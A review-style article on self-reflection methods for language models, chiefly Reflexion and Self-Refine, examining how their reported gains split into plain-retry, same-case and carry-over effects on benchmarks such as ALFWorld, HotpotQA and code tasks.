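# Case-bound reflection in language models: Reflexion, Self-Refine and the transfer of lessons to new cases

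## Self-reflection loops, and what it means for a gain to carry over

In research on large language models, self-reflection is a family of methods in which a model criticises its own attempt at a problem and then uses the criticism to do better. A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed afterwards, and on its prompt, the text it receives each time it runs. Changing the weights takes far more computation than adding a sentence to the prompt. Self-reflection methods change only the prompt. The model writes down what went wrong, and a program copies those words into the next prompt.

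Much of this research concerns agents, which are language models that act on an environment such as a website or a simulated house. The model writes an action, the environment returns an observation as text, and the model chooses its next action based on both. The record of actions and observations from one attempt is called a trajectory. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, point out that an agent's policy, the way it picks its actions, depends on its prompt as well as its weights. An agent can therefore learn, in a sense, by rewriting its prompt, and a person can read what it has supposedly learned.

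### The loop, and two ways to run it

The basic loop has four steps. First, the model attempts the problem. The system then judges the attempt using a simulator's success signal, software tests, a known correct answer, or the model's own opinion. Next, the model writes a reflection that identifies the mistake and proposes what to do instead. Finally, the model tries again with the reflection in its prompt. Some systems use one model (the actor) for the attempt and another (the reflector) for the criticism, but often a single model does both with different prompts.

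In their critical survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues count three stages instead: initial response, feedback and refinement. Keeping the judgement separate from the criticism shows where outside knowledge enters. If a program checks each attempt against the correct answer and stops the loop at the first success, the model is working with an answer key, which the literature calls "oracle labels". Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic because a user who already has the correct answer doesn't need the model.

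The loop comes in two versions. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has the model revise one output within a single session, with the earlier draft still in its context. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the agent start the same problem afresh, keeping only its notes. Criticism of a draft can refer to a particular phrase and means little without the draft. Notes for a fresh start have to make sense alone, but they can still include details of the specific case, such as which drawer held a mug, because the room will be the same on the next attempt.

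Surveys classify Reflexion differently. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) groups it with Self-Refine, among methods that adapt within the same task. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, group it with methods that store lessons across episodes, although they also say that feedback without training generally improves a single episode and leaves the model unchanged for later tasks. The surveys differ mostly in what they mean by "episode". If an episode is one attempt, Reflexion does carry notes across episodes, but only within the same problem. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) uses the word more broadly, calling methods "intra-episode" if they spend extra computation on one problem instance and "inter-episode" if they apply experience to new instances. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same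 distinction between intra-test-time and inter-test-time evolution.

### Cases, task families and three benchmarks

"Task" is more ambiguous than "episode". Shinn and colleagues use it for a kind of goal when they describe 134 environments "across six different tasks", and for a single problem when they report, in the same section, that their agent completed 130 out of 134 tasks. Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks, by which they mean kinds of work, such as dialogue writing and code optimisation, each with many separate inputs. So a claim that a method "transfers across tasks" may mean that it works on another problem of the same kind, such as one set in a different kitchen, or on a different kind of work.

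A case is one concrete problem, either one question or one room with one goal. A task family is a set of cases of the same kind, such as all cases with a goal of the form "cool an object and put it somewhere". A reflection is case-bound if it helps with the case it was written for and few or no others. A lesson is a statement that a model draws from past attempts to use on other cases.

Three benchmarks supply many of the cases in this literature:

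- ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), is a text simulation of household chores in six task families, with a much-used test set of 134 cases in rooms that do not appear in its training set.
- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), contains about 113,000 questions built on Wikipedia, most of which require facts from more than one article.
- WebShop, by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests, in which an agent has to buy an item that fits the request.

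### Same-case gain and carry-over gain

A model that fails at a case may solve it on the second try by luck. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a second attempt can differ from the first. An agent that solves a certain case one time in five has a 36% chance of solving it at least once in two independent tries, without learning anything from the first.

Any measurement of reflection therefore needs a comparison with a retry without memory, in which the same model attempts the same case under the same limits, with no text from earlier attempts. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds its evaluation around this comparison to separate learning across attempts from "the benefit of another chance". It also gives every method the same first attempt, so methods can differ only after the first failure.

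Let *r* be the reflection on case *x*. Let S(*x*, *r*) be the score on a new attempt at *x* with *r* in the prompt, and S(*x*, none) the score on a new attempt without it. Then:

same-case gain = S(*x*, *r*) − S(*x*, none)

carry-over gain = S(*y*, *r*) − S(*y*, none), averaged over cases *y* other than *x*

Both lines use the same subtraction, and only the case differs. Many systems pool notes from dozens of cases. For these systems, *r* stands for the whole pool, and every *y* must be a case that did not contribute to it.

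*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) gives the general form of this comparison as an agent's performance with its accumulated memory minus its performance after a reset, on a matched task. The model, tools and computing budget must also match. Even then, a positive difference can mislead, because the agent with memory may be benefiting from a longer prompt rather than from well-chosen content. Comparing it with an agent that simply receives the raw history helps to separate these two effects.

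The following numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Invented example | Cases solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 40 |
| After a plain retry of the 60 failures | 50 |
| After a retry of the 60 failures with reflections | 54 |
| 100 fresh cases, one attempt each, no notes | 40 |
| 100 fresh cases, one attempt each, with the notes | 41 |

A paper that compares the first attempt with the last would report a gain of 14 points. Ten of those points come from the second chance and would have occurred without reflection. The other four are the same-case gain. The carry-over gain, which is measured separately on other cases and is not part of the 14, is 1 point.

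In the first half of the table, the agent retries only its failures, so a case once solved stays solved and the total cannot drop below 40, however bad the reflections are. On the fresh cases, however, notes can lower the score by making the agent fail a case it would have solved without them, which is called negative transfer. The score with notes could just as well have been 37. A real study with these results would also show little about carry-over. At a success rate of 40% on 100 cases, the standard error of a single score is about five points, so a one-point lift cannot be distinguished from chance.

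Actual results can be less favorable to reflection than the invented ones. Bai and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100 HotpotQA questions. It answered 36 correctly at the first attempt. With up to five attempts, it reached 50 without notes and 49 with its reflections in every later prompt. Reflection therefore scored one point lower than plain retries, with a 95% interval from minus five to plus three, so the safest reading is that it made no difference there. The 13-point gain over the first attempt would seem to come from reflection only if the plain retries were ignored.

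It is hard to say how many published gains would shrink in the same way, since many studies did not include the comparison. Kamoi and colleagues found that researchers often test self-correction against weak baselines, and they consider it unsettled whether it beats other uses of the same effort. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis, 2025) reports that plain retries after a wrong answer often outperform more elaborate reasoning frameworks. Those retries also depend on something that recognises the wrong answer. This affects the same-case gain less than the raw 14 points, because the two scores subtracted to get the same-case gain both come from runs that use the answer key to stop at the first success.

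Gains that carry over to new cases can be substantial. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents stored memories during 100 training cases and then faced 50 new cases with the memory frozen. The agent solved 39 of the 50 without memory and 47 to 49 with it, depending on which entries the system kept, a gain of 16 to 20 percentage points. The memories did not concern the new cases, though these came from the same distribution as the training cases.

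### Near cases and far ones

"Other cases" can be similar to the original case or very different from it. Suppose an agent fails to put a clean apple in a fridge and writes three notes. "The apple is on the second counter" helps only in that kitchen. "Wash the object before carrying it to its destination" should help with every cleaning goal in every house. "If an action has no effect twice, try something else" might even help in an online shop.

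The closest useful test of whether a gain carries over is a new case from the same family. The next step is a new family, such as heating goals after practice on cleaning goals, followed by a new domain, where the environment itself changes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* similarly separates replays of the same or a nearly identical episode, unseen variants from the same family, and distinct tasks that share some structure with the old ones. It requires that near-duplicates and answers be kept out of the test cases, because otherwise an agent can look up an old solution and appear to have learned something general.

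Benchmarks differ in how finely they separate kinds of transfer. ALFWorld has one test set in familiar rooms with the objects rearranged and another in unfamiliar rooms. Both contain the same six families of task, so a good score on the 134 unfamiliar-room cases is evidence of transfer to new cases but provides little evidence of transfer to new kinds of goal. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 382 office tasks with separate settings for local improvement, transfer to other tasks, transfer to other professional roles, and transfer to other models. Some stored skills worked widely, but others became so specialised to one role's workflow that they lost their effect outside it. Transfer to another model differs from transfer to a new case because the case can stay the same while a different model uses the old notes.

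Some designs fall between the categories. For MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page exercises, Bai and colleagues give the agent a new instance of the same exercise at each trial, so even a "retry" requires a little carry-over.

Shalev and colleagues train a reflector on four of ALFWorld's task families and test it on the other two. They also test reflectors trained on MiniHack, a set of small grid-world games, in ALFWorld. In both tests, the reflector reads several attempts from the new family before it writes any advice. A good result therefore shows that skill at writing lessons transfers to another family. The lessons themselves are new and only have to help with further cases from the same family.

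### When there is no second attempt

A same-case gain is worth having when a reliable check exists and each attempt takes little time and compute. A programming agent can run its tests many times before anyone sees the code, so reflections that get it to a working program sooner are useful even if they don't help with the next program.

Many tasks don't allow a second attempt at the same case. Shalev and colleagues give the examples of chess, where nobody can make an opponent repeat the same moves, and cooking, where a mistake may use up the ingredients. An agent that has sent an email or placed an order also gets only one attempt, so it can benefit from the carry-over gain but not the same-case gain. Even where repeats are possible, an agent with case-bound notes starts every new case with no lessons from earlier ones and may have to rediscover the same things repeatedly. Sun, Yu and colleagues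 made this criticism in *ExpNote* (2023), the year Reflexion and Self-Refine appeared, writing that most reflection-based methods help a model only "in the same case".

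## Reflexion: notes for the next attempt at the same case

Reflexion uses each note it produces only in later attempts at the same problem. Shinn and colleagues present the method as reinforcement learning in words. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a numerical score, called a reward, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Reflexion instead turns the score into a few sentences of advice for the next prompt.

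### From a failed attempt to a note

The method has an actor, an evaluator, a reflector and a memory. In ALFWorld, the actor follows ReAct, a prompting format in which the model writes short thoughts between its actions. For questions that need no searching, it uses chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

How the evaluator scores an attempt depends on the benchmark. For HotpotQA, a program checks whether the agent's answer exactly matches the known one. For programming problems, the agent writes its own unit tests, which run its code on example inputs and compare the outputs with the expected results. ALFWorld signals when a goal is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong, so Shinn and colleagues added a rule that ends the attempt if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes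 more than 30 actions. They also tried having a language model make that judgement.

The reflector reads the failed trajectory, the score and any notes already in memory, and writes a new note. The ALFWorld code prompts it for a "concise, new plan of action" that mentions specific actions the agent should have taken. The loop continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

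Shinn and colleagues call the trajectory short-term memory and the notes long-term memory, but the actor sees only the last three notes on ALFWorld and HotpotQA, and only the last one on programming problems. They set this limit to keep the prompt within the length that models could handle at the time.

*CoMem* (2026), which proposes a different kind of memory, gives the loop as a formula:

*y*ₖ ∼ p(· | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ₋₁)

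Here *x* is the case, *y*ₖ is the *k*th attempt, and each *r* is a reflection on an earlier failure. The language model is p, and ∼ means that the attempt is drawn at random from the model's possible outputs. The formula leaves out the limit of three notes. It has only one *x* because every reflection comes from the case that the agent is about to attempt again.

For ALFWorld and WebShop, the code that Shinn and colleagues released keeps a separate list of notes for each case, so a note from case 7 can only reach another attempt at case 7. The code for programming tasks starts with an empty list for every problem, and once the attempts at that problem are over, the notes survive only in a log file that no later prompt includes. Nothing in the release searches old notes or combines notes from different cases. The original paper is less clear on this point, since its phrase "lessons learned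 over several trials" could be read to mean that the agent keeps one set of notes across cases.

When the agent retries the same case, a note that is true of only one room does the agent no harm and may even be more useful than a general rule.

### The mug and the desk lamp

Shinn and colleagues illustrate the method with an ALFWorld case. The room has a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves, a safe, a garbage can and a laundry hamper. The goal is to examine a mug with the desk lamp.

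In the first attempt, the agent plans to find and take a mug, then find and use a lamp. It searches the drawers without success and goes to desk 1, which holds both things it needs, a mug and a desk lamp, along with a credit card, a laptop, a pen and a pencil. It picks up the mug and writes that it must now find a lamp, starting with desk 1. The command to go there has no effect, presumably because the agent is already there. It moves to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. The agent writes that it has found a desk lamp, although none is listed there, and tries twice to use it. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

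The reflection on this failure has five sentences, which do quite different jobs.

| Content of the sentence | Kind of statement | Where it could help |
|---|---|---|
| The plan was to find a mug, then find and use a lamp | Account of the failed attempt | Nowhere by itself |
| The goal is to examine the mug with the lamp | Restatement of the goal | Nowhere new, since the prompt already contains the goal |
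| The agent should have looked for the lamp first, then the mug | General rule | Any lamp case, if the rule is sound |
| The lamp was on desk 1 | Fact about this room | Any case with the lamp in the same place |
| Next time, go to desk 1, find the lamp, look for the mug and examine it | Plan for this room | Any case with the lamp in the same place |

In the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1. There it writes out the same plan as in the first attempt, word for word, which is to find and take a mug, then find and use a lamp. It takes the mug, writes out the plan again, turns on the lamp and succeeds after three actions.

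The trace gives little support to Shinn and colleagues' claim that the agent corrects its reasoning by recognising that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The one general rule in the reflection never appears in the second attempt, and the agent takes the mug first, as before. That order was right because, according to Shridhar and colleagues, goals of this kind require the agent to turn on the light while holding the object. A trace in *ExpeL* (2023), a later system that uses Reflexion to gather practice attempts, shows another agent turning on a desk lamp and then trying to examine several mugs. Each time, the environment responds that nothing happens.

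If the rule is about looking and not taking, it adds nothing to the fact of where the lamp was. The agent obeyed it by going first to the desk with the lamp, but an agent that knew only the lamp's location would have done the same.

The first attempt failed because the agent overlooked a lamp on the list and then made one up. Advice such as "reread the list of objects here before moving on" or "use only objects that the environment has listed" might have helped in many rooms, but the reflection contains neither. In it, the agent blames the wrong step, and the useful part is the location it mentions in passing. A fresh attempt without notes might also have reached desk 1 early and succeeded, so even the location's value is an inference from a single trace.

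Some of the paper's HotpotQA examples have similar problems, with reflections that misdiagnose the error. One question asks for the best-known role, in the British sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*, of an actor who also appeared in the film *Grown-Ups*. The agent first gets it wrong by looking up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's star, who is not in the film's cast list. The agent writes in its reflection that it should have looked up Gorden Kaye, but it gets the question right by looking up Sam Kelly, who is in both. Another question asks which profession two writers share. The agent answers "novelist and screenwriter" when the accepted answer is just "novelist", and its reflection is that it should consider that they may have several professions in common. Shinn and colleagues print these reflections below both attempts, so it isn't certain that the agent had them in its prompt the second time.

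The wording of these notes is also tied to the question. Two give advice for "when attempting this question". A note on a question about the American Revolutionary War includes the accepted answer, the New York and New Jersey campaign, which ties it even more closely to that question.

### Facts about a case and facts about a room

Soon after Reflexion appeared, Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2023) warned in *CLIN* that an insight such as the desk-lamp reflection, which says to go to desk 1 to find the lamp, "may have limited value (or even hurt)" in a different environment or task. The first cause of case-boundness is therefore that reflections store facts that are true of only one case. In a new case, such a fact is useless at best and can send the agent to the wrong desk.

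The lamp's location may not be specific to this one case, however. ALFWorld builds its cases from 120 rooms and changes the movable objects, so several cases can share a room. *SkillGen* (2025) includes a trace in which the agent must examine a bowl with a desk lamp. The furniture matches that in the Reflexion example, and the lamp is again on desk 1, though the desk now also holds two alarm clocks. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) includes another bowl case, in a room whose description begins with the same furniture, and the lamp is on desk 1 there too. These few printed examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the lamp's position depends on the room rather than the case. If Reflexion had shared its notes between cases, the note about the lamp might have helped with a few others, provided the program could tell which cases took place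 in the same room.

Majumder and colleagues tested this kind of carry-over directly in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments. Their agent, CLIN, writes notes about cause and effect, for example that opening the fridge is necessary to get the apple juice. When CLIN moved from one goal to a related one in the same environment, such as from boiling a substance to freezing it, its average score was 13 points higher than without memory. They attribute the gain to facts about the environment, such as where the juice was. When the goal stayed the same but the environment was new, the gain was only about 4 points, from 48.6 to 52.7, even though CLIN had practised in ten other environments and was prompted to write advice that would suit a new one. The two tests used different sets of cases, so the difference between the gains is only suggestive.

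The average of 4 points also includes some large losses. On one pick-and-place task, the score in new environments fell from 92.5 without memory to 59.2 with it. In the 2024 version of the paper, Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that some memories may be too specific and do harm.

Reflexion's notes probably fill up with particulars for several reasons. The reflector is prompted for specific actions, and the notes never have to work on any other case. The actor's prompt also already includes two worked examples of ALFWorld cases. Majumder and colleagues found that correct solutions to similar tasks, like those used as worked examples in such prompts, overlap by more than 80% with the solution to the new task. An agent with such examples already has the general procedure, so it mostly lacks knowledge of the particular room, which a note can supply.

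Shinn and colleagues come close to this explanation. They describe two ways that memory helps in ALFWorld. In some failures, the agent made an early mistake that is easy to identify, and its note gives a different action or plan to try. In others, there are too many drawers and shelves to check in one attempt, and the notes let the agent search the room thoroughly over several attempts. A record of which drawers are empty is useful only in that room.

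### The 2023 results

The models in these experiments were far weaker than current ones, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. How Shinn and colleagues obtained the scores still matters, because many later papers use Reflexion as a baseline or build on its loop.

Besides ALFWorld, HotpotQA and WebShop, the Reflexion paper used three sets of programming problems. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short functions from a description. LeetcodeHardGym, which the paper introduced, has 40 difficult problems from the practice site LeetCode, all published after GPT-4's training cutoff.

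| Benchmark | Cases | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-3 | 134 | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA with Wikipedia search, GPT-4 | 100 | 39% | 51% |
| HotpotQA with the relevant text supplied, GPT-4 | 100 | 68% | 80% |
| HumanEval, Python, GPT-4 | full set | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, translated into Rust, GPT-4 | 50 hardest | 60% | 68% |
| MBPP, Python, GPT-4 | full set | 80.1% | 77.1% |
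| MBPP, translated into Rust, GPT-4 | subset | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetcodeHardGym, Python, GPT-4 | 40 | 7.5% | 15.0% |

On ALFWorld, the agent completed a cumulative 130 of the 134 cases within 12 attempts. The comparison is better than in many later papers because the baseline agent also got repeated attempts. When the rule detected a failure, the program reset the room and the baseline agent started again without a note. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts and finished 22 points lower. Repeated attempts alone therefore don't explain the difference, at least in this run.

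Majumder and colleagues found a smaller effect when they ran both agents on the same 134 cases with GPT-4. ReAct alone solved 72.4% of the cases and Reflexion solved 79.9%, a difference of ten cases. In the family of goals that includes the mug and the lamp, ReAct alone solved 17 of 18 cases, so reflection could add at most one more.

Shinn and colleagues randomly sampled 100 questions from HotpotQA. The agent retried each question it had failed until it answered correctly or failed three times in a row. Between attempts, it learned from the answer key whether it had been right. Accuracy rose by between 12 and 25 points across three OpenAI models and two set-ups.

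That signal can by itself give away the answer when a question has only two options. In one example, the agent had to say which of two singers, Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty, had been a member of more bands. It chose Doherty and received a failure signal. On its next attempt, it credited each singer with seven bands and answered Craig, which was correct.

Shinn and colleagues report that, strangely, plain retries never solved any question the agent had failed at first, even at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which leaves a fair amount of randomness in the output. In the HotpotQA run by Bai and colleagues, plain retries did solve some of the failed questions. The models and set-ups differ, but any reflection method looks good against a baseline that gains nothing from repeated sampling.

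A further experiment tested whether a written reflection helps more than the record of the failed attempt alone. The agent had the relevant text for each question. In one condition its prompt also included its most recent trajectory, and in the other it included both the trajectory and a reflection. The reflection added 8 points. This is better evidence for the value of the reflection than a comparison with the first attempt would be, though it still concerns only the question the reflection was about.

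**Programming.** The agent used its own tests to decide when to stop. It wrote tests with short explanations, discarded any that were not valid code, and kept up to six. If its program passed them all, the agent submitted it, and the benchmark's hidden tests determined the score. If the program failed any, the agent wrote a reflection and revised the code.

The method depends on the quality of those tests. On MBPP in Python, where Reflexion lowered the score, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues attribute the poor result to this difference, since the agent submits too early when a wrong program passes its tests. That explains why there was little gain, but it doesn't really explain a loss, because a wrong first program would have counted as wrong without Reflexion too. A better explanation may be that Reflexion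 broke correct programs. Among the MBPP programs that failed the agent's own tests, 59% were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. In those cases the reflector had to explain a failure that hadn't happened. Shinn and colleagues regard this kind of error as less harmful, because the agent may identify the test as faulty and leave the code alone. The three-point drop could also be ordinary variation between runs.

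Reflexion separates the contributions of tests and reflections on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust, a language whose compiler gives detailed error messages. GPT-4 solved 60% with a single attempt. Adding reflections without tests lowered the score to 52%, because the agent could not tell when a program was already right and kept editing it. Adding tests without reflections left the score at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. The pattern makes sense, but each 8-point difference is only four problems, and the standard error of a single score on 50 problems is about seven points.

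**Where it did not help.** On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues gave the agent 100 shopping requests and stopped after four attempts because it showed no sign of improving. Its reflections were not useful either. They concluded that Reflexion struggles with tasks that require very varied exploration, and pointed to the difficulty of wording queries for a shop's search engine. The agent may also have struggled because a failed query in a shop with more than a million products rules out very little, whereas a failed search of a bedroom rules out a good share of the places where a mug could be.

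The method also made no difference for StarChat-beta, a much weaker open model, which averaged 26% on HumanEval over eight runs both with and without it. Shinn and colleagues took this to mean that useful self-correction appears only in stronger models.

In all of these experiments, the agent used each note only on the case that had produced it, so the scores do not measure whether Reflexion's notes carry over to other cases.

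### The argument for words over scores

If an agent fails after thirty actions, its final score gives little information about which action caused the failure. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Shinn and colleagues argue that language can solve it more directly, because a reflector can write a note that names the action that led to later mistakes and states what the agent should have done instead. They compare such a note to a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight during training.

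Reflexion also lists practical advantages of its method, which doesn't require training the model and produces notes that people can read. If an agent uses tools that are hard to supervise, someone could check its reflections for signs of a bad intention before it acts. The paper acknowledges that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself and isn't guaranteed to succeed.

The 8-point gain over raw trajectories supports the argument, and the Rust experiment supports it more weakly. The desk-lamp reflection is harder to reconcile with it, because the model blamed the wrong step. When the diagnosis is wrong, further reflections may not correct it. *CoMem* points out that the same model both fails and explains the failure, so successive reflections tend to repeat the same explanation.

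### A larger memory

Shinn and colleagues describe the short list of notes as a limitation and suggest replacing it with a database. One option they mention is a vector database, which represents each text as a list of numbers and can find stored texts with a similar meaning. More storage alone would not carry lessons over to new cases, because the notes would still be about one case. The notes would also have to be available in other cases, with some way to pick out the ones that apply.

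*Reflection-Based Memory For Web navigation Agents* (2025) describes a system of this kind, called ReAP, and tests it on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The system stored reflections on 80% of the tasks. For each of the remaining 70 or so, it retrieved the five stored reflections most similar to the new task and added them to the prompt. The success rate was 11 points higher than the baseline's, or about eight tasks out of 70. So reflections on past cases can help with new cases that are similar enough, if the system can find the right notes. On the tasks the baseline agent failed, the gain was 28 points, but that figure may include tasks that a plain retry would also have solved.

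## Self-Refine: critique and revision of a single draft

Reflections in Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues call feedback, are even narrower than those in Reflexion, because each is about a single draft rather than a whole case.

### One model and three prompts

A single model writes the draft, criticises it and revises it. Only the prompt changes between these jobs. Let *x* be the input, *y*ₜ the draft after *t* revisions and *fb*ₜ the feedback on that draft. M is the model, D, F and R are the prompts for drafting, feedback and revision, and ∥ joins two texts. The steps are:

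*y*₀ = M(D ∥ *x*)

*fb*ₜ = M(F ∥ *x* ∥ *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = M(R ∥ *x* ∥ *y*₀ ∥ *fb*₀ ∥ … ∥ *y*ₜ ∥ *fb*ₜ)

Most of these prompts contain worked examples of a single task. The examples in D pair an input with an output. Those in F add feedback on the output, and those in R add both feedback and an improved output. For the acronym task, D has 15 titles with their acronyms, while F and R use three longer examples, which Madaan and colleagues scored and improved by hand.

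The loop ends when the feedback signals that the draft is good enough or when the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in the main experiments. A run with that limit takes up to nine model calls, one for the first draft and two for each round.

The third formula includes every earlier draft for the current input, with its feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. When the input is finished, the algorithm returns only the final draft. The next input starts from the first formula, which doesn't include feedback from earlier inputs. In the code optimisation experiment, the model received the same three prompts for every program.

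A revision can also be worse than the draft before it. In one acronym example, the model scored its four successive attempts 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, as it replaced an easily pronounced acronym with a harder one and then returned to a modified version of the easier one. For acronyms and dialogue, the system therefore keeps the version the model scored highest. In the dialogue experiment, it excluded the first draft from that choice, however good the draft was.

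### The results of 2023

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models that are now long out of date. The results below are percentages for GPT-4, the strongest of the three.

| Kind of work | What the score counts | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | Comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
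| Acronyms | Comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Constrained generation | Coverage of the required words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code readability | Variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Code optimisation | Programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

In sentiment reversal, the model rewrites a positive review as a negative one, or the reverse. In constrained generation, it writes a sentence that uses 20 to 30 given words. The mathematics problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with 1,319 test questions.

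Madaan and colleagues put the average improvement at about 20 points, but this average combines scores that measure different things. In the first three rows, a language model compared the first draft with the revised one and picked the better. The two dialogue figures are the shares of comparisons won by each version, so they add up to 100. If revision had made no difference, the split would have been about 50 to 50, so a 49-point lead means the revised reply won 25 points more often than chance. For sentiment reversal, the revision won 36.2% of the comparisons, lost 3.8% and tied the rest.

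The sentiment result also needs care because GPT-3.5's first drafts already had the right sentiment almost every time. According to an automatic classifier, they had it in 100% of the reviews the model had to make positive and 92% of those it had to make negative, and the second figure rose to 93.6% after Self-Refine. The judges compared how strongly and vividly each version expressed the sentiment, so the gain came from changes like replacing "disappointing" with "utterly terrible".

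People preferred the revised versions too. The judges were the researchers themselves, who compared 150 examples per task without knowing which version was which. They preferred the revision by 75% to 21% on sentiment, 48% to 20% on dialogue and 45% to 12% on acronyms, with the rest tied.

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Averaged over the three models, the constrained generation score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 in that round, then to 46.7 and 49.7 in the next two. The code optimisation score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round and by less than two points over the next two.

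Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the gain came merely from producing more text. They had ChatGPT write four separate outputs for each input, without feedback, and asked people to compare them with the Self-Refine output. People still preferred the Self-Refine output to all four. This result supports the method, and the test is close to a comparison with retrying without memory. However, all four outputs came from the first-draft prompt, whose wording later proved to matter a great deal.

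On math word problems, GPT-3.5 gained nothing from Self-Refine, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained 0.2 points each. The gains were small because the feedback missed errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of instances, although it had answered only about three quarters of the questions correctly. A chain of reasoning can look consistent even when one line contains a wrong operation. When Madaan and colleagues used an answer key to select only wrong answers for revision, GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, ChatGPT from 74.8% to 76.2% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.8%.

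Self-Refine examines 35 failures from mathematics and code optimisation. In 61% of them the feedback proposed an unsuitable fix, and in another 33% it put the error in the wrong place. The model applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6%. Across the literature, Kamoi and colleagues similarly found that models can generally revise when they have reliable feedback but have difficulty producing it.

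### Feedback that points at the draft

The feedback prompt calls for criticism that is "actionable", meaning that it contains a concrete action likely to improve the output, and "specific", meaning that it identifies concrete phrases in the output to change. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. The feedback identifies the loop as the problem and recommends the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and the revised program is a single line of arithmetic.

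To test whether such precise feedback mattered, Madaan and colleagues replaced it with generic advice, such as a request to improve the code's efficiency, or removed it and let the model revise without feedback.

| Kind of work | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

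Specific feedback scored highest every time, but only the sentiment result is decisive. The margin of error on the 27.5 is about 3.5 points, which is larger than the spread in that row, and for acronyms it is about eight points. The 0 for sentiment probably means that the judge never preferred an unguided revision, not that the model failed to reverse any review, since these scores are shares of comparisons won.

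In a further test on sentiment reversal, the model received only the statement "something is wrong" as feedback. The judge still preferred the revised reviews 73% of the time, down from 85% with full feedback. When the judge compared how dramatic the writing was, the rate fell further, from 80% to 59%. Much of the improvement therefore came from a bare signal to try harder, and the rest came from the details in the feedback.

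Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on specificity in *SRPO*, which uses reflections to train a model. The model writes two to five bullet points about an attempt. It is then trained towards the choices it would make with those points in its prompt, so that it can work without them. Liu and colleagues examined 500 reflections on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Of the reflections that failed to help, 42% offered generic advice such as "check the arithmetic carefully", 35% misdiagnosed the error, and 23% concerned problems that needed knowledge the model lacked. Liu and colleagues do not report how many reflections failed to help. Madaan and colleagues had found similar faults in a sample of Self-Refine's dialogue feedback, of which 30% was too generic and 25% was incorrect.

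The precision that makes feedback most helpful for the current draft also makes it harder to reuse later. A comment about a particular phrase is useless once the phrase is gone. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT design a web page for an imaginary ice cream parlour, its feedback included setting the heading to 48 pixels and making the container light blue, but the next page may need neither change. General feedback applies more widely but tends to repeat the assignment. "Improve the efficiency of the code" fits every program in the test set, but the model had already been told to make the program faster.

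Some feedback falls between these extremes. One program in the code experiment used six nested loops to try every combination of coins that made up an amount, and the feedback led to a version that builds up the answer from smaller amounts. The remark about six loops applies only to that program, but the better technique would speed up many others. Madaan and colleagues' example of specific feedback, "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", would also apply to many slow programs. Their definition of "specific" covers both identifying the place to change in the draft and choosing a remedy, and their experiment did not test the two separately. A lesson for new cases would have to be roughly the remedy without the reference to a place in the draft.

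As a control, Liu and colleagues trained the model with each problem paired with a reflection it had written about a different problem, chosen at random and of similar length.

| Reflection used in training | AIME score | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 54.2 |
| Written about another problem | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| Fixed general advice for every problem | 67.8 | 57.2 |
| Written about the same problem | 73.3 | 64.7 |

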